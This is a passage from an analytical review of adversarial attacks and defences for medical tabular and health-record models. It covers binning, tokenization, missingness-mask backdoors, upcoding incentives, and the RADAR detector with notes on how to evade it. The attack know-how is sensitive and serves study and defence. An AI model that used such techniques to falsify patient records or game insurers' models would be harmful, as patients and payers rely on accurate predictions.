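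The pattern is similar for budgets. Against the plain neural network, FGSM's success stopped rising at a budget of 1 on Adult, 0.5 on Compas and 0.1 on Electricity. On the numerical datasets, it stopped rising at budgets from 0.07 (particle-physics data) to 0.3 (speech sounds, wine and breast cancer). Attacks on Adult and Compas needed larger budgets than those on the numerical datasets, but two datasets are weak evidence, and Electricity has only one categorical variable. Scaling could explain some of the variation, because min-max scaling squeezes most values together when a feature has a few extreme ones. A change of 0.07 can then be very large compared with the differences between ordinary records.

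Model accuracy also confounds the comparison. The success formula in *TabAttackBench* counts every altered record that the model gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression was 63.7% accurate on the particle-physics data, so an attack that did nothing would score 36.3%. On the breast-cancer data, where the plain neural network was 97.4% accurate, the same attack would score 2.6%.

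The earlier study has a different problem with accuracy, which shows up when its success rates are set beside the accuracy of the models:

| Dataset | Type | Accuracy of logistic regression (%) | DeepFool success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Mixed | 85.3 | 82.7 |
| German credit | Mixed | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| COMPAS | Mixed | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Diabetes | Numerical | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Breast cancer | Numerical | 98.3 | 98.4 |

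The two columns are almost the same, probably because DeepFool flipped nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, which became correct and counted as failures. The gap between 98.4% on breast cancer and 82.7% on Adult would then reflect the models' accuracy, not how easy they were to attack.

FGSM's results in that study are more informative about one-hot coding. FGSM changed an average of 3.7 features per record on Adult and 3.9 on COMPAS. Both datasets have four numerical features in the study, and the attack left the categories almost unchanged. Its success rates were close to DeepFool's. One-hot coding therefore kept the attack away from the categories but didn't protect the predictions, because changing a few numbers was enough to alter them. However, the budget of 0.3 was large, and a smaller one might have given a different result.

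The distances in *TabAttackBench* also need care because they probably come from different attack budgets. He and colleagues say they compared distances with a standard budget of 0.3 for PGD. On Adult, which has 105 columns, that budget limits the L2 distance to 0.3 × √105, or 3.07, but PGD averaged 4.42 against the plain neural network. An appendix lists a budget of 1 as the best for that combination. On housing data, distances were about three times as large for two of the models as for the other two. The paper attributes this to the models' architecture, but the appendix gives the two models with larger distances three times the budget.

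### A measurement with a cut-off

Conversely, researchers can turn a measurement into a category. Suppose one model uses only whether lactate is at least 2.0 mmol/L, and adds 0.6 to the risk score if it is. Another model uses the lactate value itself, scaled from 0 to 10 mmol/L, with a weight of 3. The table shows how much each score changes.

| Change in lactate (mmol/L) | Continuous value | Cut-off at 2.0 |
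|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.9 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | +0.06 | +0.60 |
| 2.1 to 9.0 | +2.07 | 0 |

With a cut-off, most changes to a measurement have no effect because they don't cross it. A change of 0.2 that crosses the cut-off at 2.0 has ten times as much effect as in the continuous model, and a repeat blood test could easily differ by that much. A patient's exposure to attack therefore depends largely on how close the measurement is to the cut-off.

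Binning, which sorts a measurement into two or more such ranges, also blocks gradients. The score is flat on both sides of 2.0, so its slope is 0 and FGSM doesn't change lactate. Testing only with FGSM would therefore make the lactate input look safe, but an attacker can try the neighbouring ranges without using the slope. In the 912-entry records of Sun and colleagues, with each measurement sorted into ten ranges, testing both neighbours of every entry would take only 1,824 queries at most. Any attack designed for diagnosis codes would also work, since a binned measurement is another category.

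A white-box attacker can also replace the step with a smooth ramp when calculating gradients. The ramp slopes upwards at a lactate of 1.9, so the attacker learns that raising lactate should raise the score. The attacker then checks the altered value on the real model.

### Thermometer encoding and its defeat

Image researchers have already tested whether binning can stop attacks. In 2018, Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, which replaces each number with a row of 0s and 1s that fills up as the number rises. As *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines it, entry k of L is 1 if the value is greater than k/L. With ten levels, three scaled lactate values become:

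| Scaled lactate | One-hot bins | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0010000000 | 1100000000 |
| 0.35 | 0001000000 | 1110000000 |
| 0.75 | 0000000100 | 1111111000 |

In one-hot bins, moving a value from 0.25 to 0.35 changes two entries, and so does moving it from 0.25 to 0.75. In the thermometer code, the first move changes one entry and the second changes five. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library, points out that the thermometer code therefore preserves the order of the values.

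The encoding was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives two reasons why it might work. First, changes too small to reach the next level disappear, so 0.72 and 0.75 get the same code. Second, the steps make gradients hard to compute. Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack they had adapted to the codes.

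*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that images altered to fool a model without thermometer encoding cut the accuracy of a model with it to 67%. This was more damage than the white-box attack did, even though a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and should do at least as much damage as one who has never seen it. The white-box attack must therefore have been missing adversarial examples. Gradient attacks could find them by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Against these attacks, thermometer encoding gave little protection by itself, and combining it with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

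*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* describes the encoding as essentially a form of rounding meant to break gradient descent. Its experiments on small photographs suggest that no such rounding is likely to work on them, because coarse rounding reduces accuracy too much.

Rounding has the same weakness on a patient record with many measurements. Suppose scaled values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nine cut-offs divide them into ten equal ranges, and the attacker can move each value by 0.01. About 18% of the values lie close enough to a cut-off to cross it. In a record with 912 entries, the attacker can still change about 164 of them, each by a whole level.

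### Laboratory values as tokens

Record foundation models use binning again. These models learn from large collections of patient histories, and researchers then adapt them to many prediction tasks. Like language models, they read a sequence of tokens, so each laboratory value has to become one or more tokens. The usual method sorts the results of each test into ten equally common ranges, or deciles. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, from October 2026, still uses deciles.

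In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of writing these tokens. Joint coding uses a single token for "glucose, third decile", while factorised coding uses one token for glucose and another for the third decile, which all tests share. They trained models on the records of about 2 million patients at a children's hospital. Joint coding did better on 73 of 74 prediction tasks, but its average advantage in AUC was only 0.008.

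Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, found a similar advantage for joint tokens in adult records. They found no consistent improvement from using 20, 30 or 100 ranges instead of ten. They also point out that potassium values of 5.5 and 7.0 mEq/L are likely to get the same decile token, even though they carry different risks to the heart.

Both studies measured accuracy, not resistance to attack, so the consequences for an attacker are inferred from how the tokens work. Deciles are narrow where many patients' values fall and wide at the extremes. If sodium follows a bell curve with a mean of 138 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 5, the two middle deciles are each about 1.3 mmol/L wide, and the top one starts at 144.4. Raising sodium from 137 to 140 moves it up two deciles, whereas raising it from 145 to 160 leaves the token unchanged. Small errors would therefore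 matter most for patients with ordinary results. To hide a very high potassium, an attacker would have to lower it below the top decile.

The effect of a one-decile change depends on what the model has learned about neighbouring tokens, because the coding does not specify that the third decile of glucose is next to the fourth. Lee and colleagues found that training had arranged the embeddings in order in models with 100 ranges, so a change to the next range should usually have a small effect. The order may be less reliable for rare tests, which have few examples per token.

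Some encodings keep a usable gradient. Lee and colleagues also tested soft discretization, which blends the embeddings of two neighbouring deciles according to where the value lies between them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of ordinary deciles. Soft discretization would give a white-box attacker a gradient to follow, but a hospital could use the same gradient to test its own model. The blending would also remove the sudden jumps at the cut-offs.

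Montgomery, Igel and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?*, compared methods on Danish hospital records. One of them combines a code and its value like this:

combined embedding = γ(code) × value + β(code)

Here γ and β are functions that the model learns. The code sets how strongly the value counts, so an attacker who changed a test's code would also change the effect of every later adjustment to its value. As a practical default, Montgomery and colleagues recommend a hybrid that sorts the value into a range but still passes it on as a number. The hybrid keeps the ranges in order but, like any binning, gives all values within a range the same number. In their experiments, laboratory values improved long-term predictions only modestly. Altering those values could still do harm, because a model can respond strongly to an unusual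 value that rarely helps it on real patients.

The cut-offs may be easy to learn. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) calculated deciles from the MIMIC data, then applied the same cut-offs at two other sites. Researchers can get access to MIMIC, so someone without access to either site's model could work out which small changes would produce a different token.

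Tokens can also record that a doctor ordered a test. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a laboratory test produces one token when ordered and more when the result arrives. Guo and colleagues found that adding such steps improved performance on 64 of their 74 tasks, so the models use them. If an attacker deleted an alarming result but not the order, the model would still have evidence that a doctor had been worried.

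### Noisy questions are not attacks

A language-model agent can query a hospital database and read the numbers as text, so it doesn't need fixed ranges. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on questions about MIMIC-IV patients. Seven proprietary or large open-weight models correctly answered an average of 62.2% of the "clean" questions and 37.9% of the "noise" questions. GPT-5.4 fell from 78.3% to 55.8% and Kimi-K2.5 from 82.4% to 37.1%.

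Qiao and colleagues wrote pairs of questions and left the database unaltered, so these figures don't measure the effect of an attack on the records. The two questions in each pair differ in one condition, and the records can answer only one of them. One noise question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. The potassium result came at 10:00 and the only insulin dose was at 09:00, so the correct response is that there was no such dose. An agent that reports the 09:00 dose has overlooked the order of events.

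The noise questions differ from adversarial examples, in which the attacker searches for a change that makes the model miss an answer that is still correct. Noise changes the correct answer, and nobody selected these questions to fool a particular model. The scoring also differs. An agent passes a noise question only if it declines to answer and has found evidence for declining, so the drop of 24 points measures how much worse the agents are at recognising unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's tasks raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-14B, from 5.9% to 62.6% on the noise questions.

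A real attack on such an agent might change the potassium result in the database from 6.1 to 5.9, which EHR-RobustGym doesn't test. Even an agent that followed every step correctly would then apply the question's cut-off to a false number.

### Missingness masks as hidden inputs

The software derives the missingness mask from which measurements exist, so no clinician enters it. If someone deletes the lactate result from the 71-year-old's June record, the scaled value goes from 0.25 to the filler value of 0.10 and the mask goes from 1 to 0. The L2 distance between the original and altered inputs is 1.01, and nearly all of it comes from the mask, which her doctors never see; they see only that a test result is missing.

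Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, showed how strongly a model can come to depend on such columns. A backdoor attack tampers with the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a record contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Earlier backdoor attacks on health records altered the measured values, but this one used a pattern of missing entries as the trigger. The attacked models predict hospital deaths from 17 variables over 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. Each patient's mask, which marks the missing values, has 816 yes/no entries.

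After Joe and colleagues tampered with just 2% of the training records, putting the trigger into test records lowered the AUPR by as much as 0.45. On unaltered records, the AUPR fell by only about 0.01 on average, so a hospital that checked the model's accuracy in the usual way would probably not notice the attack. Someone who inspected the masks might still spot a random trigger. On average 57% of the entries in these data are missing, but they follow a typical pattern, and a random set can look different even at the same rate. Joe and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder on genuine masks and used it to generate triggers that resemble them.

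The experiment shows that a model can learn to let the mask override the measurements, but not that a model trained on clean data has the same weakness. An evasion attack on a model trained on clean data couldn't plant a trigger, so it would have to find tests whose removal or addition already changes the prediction. Some of those changes would reflect real patterns in which tests doctors order. Limiting how far each measured value can move would not rule out these attacks, since deleting a result changes the mask.

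## Who could alter a code or a measurement in practice?

Someone would have to gain access to the hospital's laboratory records to delete the 71-year-old's lactate result, whereas a coder can add a diagnosis to her bill just by picking another code. The attacks described so far presuppose both kinds of access.

### How each entry reaches the record

In American hospitals, coders typically work from the discharge summary, the doctor's account of the stay, according to *Upcoding in medicare*. Their codes put the admission into a diagnosis-related group, which largely determines what Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays for it. Coding happens after the patient has left, so a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours of a stay can't use these codes at the bedside. Falsifying them can affect only later predictions, such as the risk of readmission.

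A laboratory analyser measures sodium and usually sends the result to the record electronically. Nobody chooses the number, which affects the hospital's payment mainly through the diagnosis code it supports. For example, a sodium of 132 mmol/L can justify a code for low sodium, which may raise the payment.

| Entry | Who or what produces it | Easiest way to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing code | Coder reading the discharge summary | Choose another code |
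| Code added by an insurer | Reviewer reading old charts | Submit an extra code |
| Sodium or lactate | Laboratory analyser | Swap the sample or edit the stored result |
| Respiratory rate | Nurse counting breaths | Type another number |
| Home glucose reading | Patient's own sensor | Upload a false reading |
| Missingness mask | Software | Order or cancel a test |

The last row needs no falsification at all, because any doctor can order a test.

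### The argument from billing

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) argues that motives for attacks already exist in American medical billing. Providers want to maximise payments, while insurers want to minimise them and increasingly use machine learning to flag suspicious claims. Providers influence those decisions through the records they submit. Some practise upcoding, recording a more severe or expensive code than the patient's condition or treatment supports. Some physicians exaggerate how long anaesthesia lasted, so a continuous quantity can also be manipulated if a person reports it and it affects payment.

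One of their examples involves no false entry. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended coding the component diseases instead. In the article's illustration, an insurer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity. The approved version drops metabolic syndrome and adds high blood pressure and two disorders of blood fats. That flips four entries in multi-hot columns, and every code can be true. (The illustration gives 401.0 as the code for benign hypertension. In ICD-9-CM, 401.0 is malignant hypertension, a far more dangerous condition, so a coder who copied it would be upcoding by accident.)

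Finlayson and colleagues expect the same motives to lead to attacks in which software searches for the combination of codes that pays the most or is least likely to be rejected.

### What a code is worth

There are good official figures for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients and the government pays them a sum per person that depends on recorded diagnoses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the prices for an 80-year-old man in 2022. They amount to a linear model with binary inputs:

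annual payment = $6,726 + $1,284 × (diabetes) + $3,620 × (vascular disease)

With diabetes alone, the insurer receives $8,010. Adding vascular disease raises this to $11,630, so switching one entry from 0 to 1 increases the payment by 45%.

MedPAC projects that differences in coding will make Medicare Advantage enrollees' risk scores in 2026 about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A cut required by law reduces the gap to about 4%, which still costs $22 billion. Insurers find extra codes by searching prescriptions for signs of unrecorded diseases, visiting patients at home, and paying doctors to confirm diagnoses on a pre-filled form.

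The $22 billion is not a measure of fraud. It includes diagnoses that are correct but that doctors in traditional Medicare, who have little financial reason to list them, leave out. The size of the gap is also in dispute. For 2022, Becker's reports in *7 Medicare Advantage numbers to know in 2026*, an analysis with contributors from the agency that runs Medicare put it at roughly 2%, against MedPAC's 10%. (That 10% is what remained after the legal cut, as Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* explains, so it isn't comparable with the 10% for 2026.)

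Measurements offer a partial check on the codes. In *Prevalence of Chronic Medical Conditions Among Medicare Advantage and Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Oseran, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used physical examinations and laboratory tests from a national survey. MedPAC reports that they found diabetes to be more common in Medicare Advantage, but not obesity or chronic kidney disease. However, another study that MedPAC cites found that Medicare Advantage data recorded obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare data did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. As Oseran and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison doesn't distinguish upcoding from fuller coding.

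Hospitals and insurers are now having the same argument about AI coding software. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports an insurers' estimate that such software added $2.3 billion to spending over three years, and a provider expert's reply that the records had become more accurate. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* cites as evidence a rise in diagnoses of severe anaemia after childbirth at some hospitals, often without the usual treatment. Haemoglobin results would be better evidence, since doctors don't give every anaemic patient a transfusion. American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), in turn, accuses some insurers of using automated rules to cut payments without reading the medical records.

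Financial incentives affect the codes that clinical models use. A model trained on records from places where doctors rarely record obesity may make inaccurate predictions for patients from a practice that records it whenever it can, even though nobody intended to manipulate the model.

### Upcoding is not yet a computed attack

Someone who upcodes, or records a false diagnosis to raise a payment, only needs to know which codes pay more. The payment formula treats the false diagnosis as its designers intended it to treat a true one. A computed attack instead uses a model's gradients or outputs to choose which entries to alter, and usually exploits a response that the model's designers didn't intend.

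Upcoding differs less from an adversarial attack when the model is a simple formula than when it is a neural network. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, suggest that upcoding can "arguably" count as an attack on reimbursement algorithms. In the two-disease formula above, the slopes are the prices, so an upcoder who reads the price list and an attacker who follows the gradient choose the same code. The billions in the MedPAC report show that people change codes for money, but they don't measure how easily a mortality model can be fooled.

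It can also be unclear whether a change causes an error or corrects one. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid but expects an insurer's risk model to reject it, so the doctor adds codes or phrases chosen to win approval. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, calls an input designed to correct a model's mistake a workaround, and argues that it may be impossible to distinguish from an attack when nobody knows the right answer for that patient. Experiments on MIMIC-III largely avoid this problem because the database records who died, but an insurer's refusal of an opioid can't be checked against a later outcome in the same way.

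### Easier ways to do harm

Someone who can edit a hospital record has little need to fool a prediction model. Deleting a penicillin allergy from the record or changing a drug dose could injure the patient directly. Lowering her recorded lactate to remove a warning works only if the staff rely on the warning and don't notice how ill she is. Finlayson agrees about murder, and told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". Matthew Lungren, a Stanford specialist in medical imaging and AI, told Axios that there are also many easier ways to commit fraud.

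Known incidents support the objection. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The newer schemes in *The Emerging Risk of AI Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (2026) involve fake identities, cloned voices and claims for invented patients, none of which requires an edit computed to fool a model. The disputes over Medicare coding don't involve one either. But a successful attack on an insurer's model would look like an ordinary approved claim, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against billing attacks than against attacks that injure patients.

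### People who only send data

Many people control only the data they submit, whereas the objection requires an attacker who can edit the whole record. A patient who uploads glucose readings from home can't change a hospital's drug orders. A drug company supplies a regulator with trial data but can't edit the regulator's files.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that if regulators let algorithms judge whether a treatment worked, a company could add adversarial noise to images or wearable-sensor readings taken after treatment. This scenario is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to test measurements, because the company would profit directly from the altered values. The company could also plausibly have white-box access, since a regulator would probably have to disclose the algorithm so that companies could plan their trials. With its own copy, the company could query the algorithm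 without limit. A patient at home would normally have neither the parameters nor a way to run thousands of queries.

The *Science* article proposes storing a digital fingerprint of the data at the moment of capture, which would reveal any later edit. This suits measurements better than codes, because it would expose a lactate value that someone changed after the analyser reported it, but not a diagnosis that was already false when a doctor typed it.

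### Insurers' models

The case for testing altered codes is strongest where providers submit claims to an insurer's model. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) describes current practice as essentially guessing and checking which combinations of codes win approval. Clinicians told Finlayson that they get no formal feedback on why insurers deny claims. Some providers were already investing in software to optimise their billing.

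An attacker can make repeated queries in this setting, but not in the way most black-box attacks require. MedAttacker, for example, needs a numerical score after every substitution, but an insurer typically returns only a decision. A hospital that resubmitted one claim thousands of times would also attract attention.

A hospital can still learn how an insurer treats codes by comparing claims from different patients. If the insurer denies 20% of claims with one combination of codes and 10% with another, the hospital would need about 200 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could learn a general rule, like the one about metabolic syndrome, but not the best three substitutions for a particular patient. It could also train a substitute model on its past claims and attack that, but such attacks often fail on the real target, as Mathov and colleagues found with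 intensive-care records.

Attackers are unlikely to have white-box access to a private insurer's model, as Ye and colleagues argue, but Medicare publishes its payment formula. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, warn that transparent rules are easier to game than black boxes. Consistent with this, insurers coded angina far more often than traditional Medicare did, so the government removed it from the formula. The latest version, which removed or limited other heavily coded diagnoses, lowered the 2024 coding gap by 8.8 percentage points compared with the previous version. MedPAC had expected a reduction of 6.9 points because it thought insurers would adapt faster.

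From 2027, the government will mostly ignore diagnoses that insurers add from a chart review without linking them to a visit, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). An insurer could adapt by arranging a visit at which a doctor records the same diagnosis.

Measurements matter to insurers' models when approval depends on a cut-off. Suppose an insurer pays for home oxygen only if a patient's oxygen saturation is 88% or lower. A clinic that takes readings of 90%, 88% and 89% can meet the cut-off by submitting only the 88%, without falsifying any reading. Tests of such a model should include small changes to measurements near the cut-off as well as changes to codes.

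### Tests without an attacker

Attacks can also be useful for testing a model, even if nobody intends to carry one out. Finlayson's FAQ describes them as a way to assess a model's worst-case performance on new kinds of data. Lungren doubts the fraud scenarios but wants more rigorous testing before hospitals use these models on patients. These arguments support testing both codes and measurements. A hospital that built its own model has white-box access and can run unlimited queries. A hospital that bought its model may see only the outputs, but can still query a test copy as often as the contract allows.

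A worst case may never happen by accident. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that adversarial noise in an image has almost no chance of arising randomly. The same applies to the 27 changes in a typical attack by Sun and colleagues. Even if independent errors affected exactly those entries, and each was equally likely to raise or lower the value, all 27 would go in the harmful direction only about once in 134 million times.

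Omitting or mistaking a single code is an everyday error, so attacks that change one code are closer to real accidents than attacks that change several. But an attacker picks the most damaging code out of thousands, whereas a coder usually omits one or confuses two similar ones. To prepare for accidents, a hospital could test its model by deleting each recorded code in turn from the input, which takes about four queries for a visit with four codes. For measurements, it could test common mistakes such as entering glucose in the wrong units, which changes the value by a factor of 18, far more than most published attacks allow.

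## Do defences protect both kinds of input?

A normal glucose of 5 mmol/L is 90 mg/dL. If someone enters it as 5 mg/dL, the record describes a patient close to death, and a program that checks values against the range possible in a living patient will flag the error. Range checks like this are the simplest defence, and a hospital can run them before passing the record to the model.

### Ranges, formulas and code exclusions

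| Check | An edit it catches | An edit it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | Heart-failure entry of 0.96 | Sodium from 132 to 135 mmol/L |
| Blood-gas formula | PaCO2 from 40 to 50 mmHg, pH unchanged | PaCO2 from 40 to 50 mmHg, pH lowered to match |
| Code exclusions | Type 1 diabetes added beside type 2 | Heart-failure code deleted |
| Missingness mask | Filler changed, mask still 0 | False result entered, mask 1 |

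The checks should run on the record as staff and machines entered it, before software removes outliers, averages readings and fills gaps.

These rules constrain measurements more than codes, because an attacker can usually delete a code without breaking one. Attacks such as CAA take the rules as input and search for records that obey them, so checking records against the rules leaves these attacks fewer options but doesn't block them.

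### How RADAR works

Wang and colleagues designed RADAR to detect altered series of measurements without a list of rules. It uses a recurrent autoencoder, which compresses a patient's 48 hours of measurements and then rebuilds them. The encoder reads the hours forwards and backwards, and the decoder uses attention weights to draw on the most relevant parts of the original series as it rebuilds each hour. The autoencoder learns only from unaltered records, so it should rebuild familiar patterns accurately and pull unusual values towards familiar ones.

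RADAR then compares the record x with its rebuilt version x̂ in three ways:

reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖

prediction divergence = Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for x and x̂

prediction uncertainty = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. In the last formula, sᵢ is the probability the model assigns to outcome i for the rebuilt record.

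Suppose an attack lowers a dying patient's last scaled lactate from 0.55 to 0.40, and the predicted probability of death falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The autoencoder rebuilds the lactate as 0.50 and everything else exactly, and the model gives the rebuilt record a probability of 0.62. The reconstruction error is 0.10, and the divergence between the predictions for the attacked and rebuilt records is about 0.015. The prediction of 0.62 has an uncertainty of 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely outcomes. A prediction of 0.95 would have an uncertainty of only 0.20.

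RADAR flags a record if any of the three measures exceeds its threshold. Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds so that, by their description, 95% of clean records pass each one. The three together could then flag up to 15% of clean records.

RADAR reportedly detected more than 90% of attacks. Of its three measures, prediction uncertainty contributed by far the most. RADAR did much better than MagNet, an attack detector designed for images that uses only the other two measures.

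### Large changes and reversed predictions

The evaluation used one dataset, the MIMIC-III measurements that Sun and colleagues prepared, and one LSTM that predicts death. Detection improved as the changes grew. Wang and colleagues tested perturbation budgets from 0.5 to 1.5 but don't specify the norm. When their attack stopped as soon as the prediction flipped, the largest change averaged 0.119 and the total change averaged 0.792. If the budgets limit the largest change, even the smallest budget is about four times the average needed to flip a prediction. If they limit the total change, the budgets range from somewhat below the corresponding average to about twice that amount.

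Wang and colleagues reversed the prediction for every record RADAR flagged, which makes its effect on accuracy look even better than its detection rate. Because there are only two possible outcomes, reversing a wrong prediction makes it right. If an attack makes every prediction wrong and the detector flags 95% of the records, reversing those predictions gives 95% accuracy, even if the model was right only 85% of the time before the attack. In the experiment, accuracy was higher on attacked records than on clean ones.

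Reversing flagged predictions would be risky in a hospital. Suppose one record in 1,000 is an attack, and RADAR catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean records. Among 100,000 records, it would flag 90 attacks and 4,995 clean records, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Wang and colleagues found that reversal didn't reduce accuracy on clean records, and suggest that the flagged ones were often patients the model had misclassified anyway. Elsewhere, reversal would preserve accuracy on clean records only if at least half of those flagged had wrong predictions. An attacker could also alter a record just enough to set off the alarm while leaving the model's prediction correct, so that the defence reverses it. Asking a clinician to check flagged records instead would avoid this.

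The attacker in these tests made only a limited effort to evade RADAR. The enhanced attack penalises distance from the original more heavily, but its formula doesn't include any of RADAR's three measures. A white-box attacker could add all three. Prediction uncertainty may be the easiest to evade. The tested attack's formula doesn't reward going beyond a tie between the two outcomes, so the prediction for the rebuilt record is likely to be near a tie as well. An attacker might lower the uncertainty score by requiring a clear margin for the wrong outcome.

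### Reconstruction error and sparse codes

RADAR's experiments used only measurements, and reconstruction error is harder to interpret for diagnosis codes. For example, an autoencoder that rebuilds every code as 0 would be right for nearly every column, and its L1 error would equal the number of codes in the record. A patient with ten diagnoses would then look more suspicious than a patient with one, and deleting a diagnosis would make the record look more genuine.

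A better autoencoder would give each code a probability, and the error could then be the sum of −ln(probability) over the codes present. A code with a probability of 30% would add 1.2 to the error, and one with a probability of 0.1% would add 6.9. Like the deviation measure, this error would mostly reflect how rare the diagnoses are rather than whether they are false.

Watson and Al Moubayed tested detectors on records altered by LAVA, the attack on codes. The detectors used SHAP values, which estimate how much each entry contributed to a prediction, on the theory that an attack leaves an unusual pattern of contributions. The table gives the percentage of records, altered and unaltered, that each detector classified correctly.

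| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on altered and unaltered records | 77 | 81 |
| Autoencoder | 65 | 53 |
| Variational autoencoder | 66 | 53 |
| Kernel density, an earlier method | 67 | 67 |

If half of the test records were altered, guessing would score 50%, and the autoencoders did little better than that on the Henan-Renmin data. The neural network did best, but it had been trained on examples of the same attack. In the paper's X-ray experiments, a network trained on PGD images scored 99% on PGD but 58% on the Carlini-Wagner attack. The autoencoders did better against an unfamiliar attack on X-rays, but the paper doesn't repeat that test on health records.

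### When the explanation is the target

Some attacks change a model's explanation for a prediction without changing the prediction itself. Razmi, Lou and colleagues studied such attacks on RETAIN, using MIMIC-III measurements, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*. A successful attack could direct a clinician's attention to the wrong measurement while the predicted risk stayed correct.

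In tests, RADAR caught every conventional attack on RETAIN but a much smaller share of the attacks on explanations. Two of its three measures depend on the model's prediction, which these attacks are designed to preserve. When RADAR flags one of them, reversing the prediction would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Razmi and colleagues propose passing each record through an autoencoder and explaining the rebuilt version instead. On 100 records, this restored the original explanations better than SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies. The attacks they describe were not designed to survive the rebuilding, so the comparison doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

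### Adversarial training

Detectors leave the model as it is. Adversarial training changes the model by training it on attacked records with their correct outcomes:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner step finds a harmful change δ for each training record, usually with PGD, and the outer step adjusts the parameters θ so that the model still predicts correctly. The model therefore learns to resist the changes that the inner step permits. This training doesn't target other changes, and may make the model more sensitive to them.

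The two-input model of lactate (L) and heart failure (D) shows how. Suppose training permits lactate to move by 0.3 but leaves codes alone. The model can protect itself by relying less on lactate and more on the code:

| Model | z, original record | z, lactate lowered to 0 | z, code deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: z = −1.2 + 2.0L + 1.5D | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| After: z = −1.3 + 1.0L + 2.0D | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 |

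For the patient with L = 0.3 and D = 1, the second model has a larger margin against false lactate values, but deleting the code pushes z further below 0 than in the first model. The numbers are invented, and real training could produce a different trade-off.

Simonetto and colleagues measured how adversarial training with PGD affected their five networks. The table gives the percentage of deaths in the WiDS intensive-care data that each network predicted.

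| Model | No attack, standard training | No attack, adversarial training | CAA, standard training | CAA, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 77.3 | 45.9 | 65.1 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 78.0 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| STG | 77.6 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 58.4 |

TabTransformer improved substantially, VIME hardly at all, and STG got worse both with and without an attack. These scores count only patients who died, so a model that predicted death for everyone would score 100% with or without an attack. TabNet seems to have gained most, but its 98.4% can't be interpreted as an improvement without the number of false alarms among survivors. On the loan data, adversarial training lowered TabNet's score on unaltered records from 67.4% to 0.0%, so this network can evidently shift almost entirely to one answer.

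We can also learn little about codes from these results, because CAA's L2 budget was probably too small to switch any. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) left adversarial training on discrete inputs for later work because PGD doesn't suit such inputs.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL learn from large collections of synthetic tables, then make predictions for a new task without further training. A hospital would give such a model the new patient's record and a set of past patients with known outcomes, called the context. The hospital can therefore defend the model by changing the context instead of the parameters.

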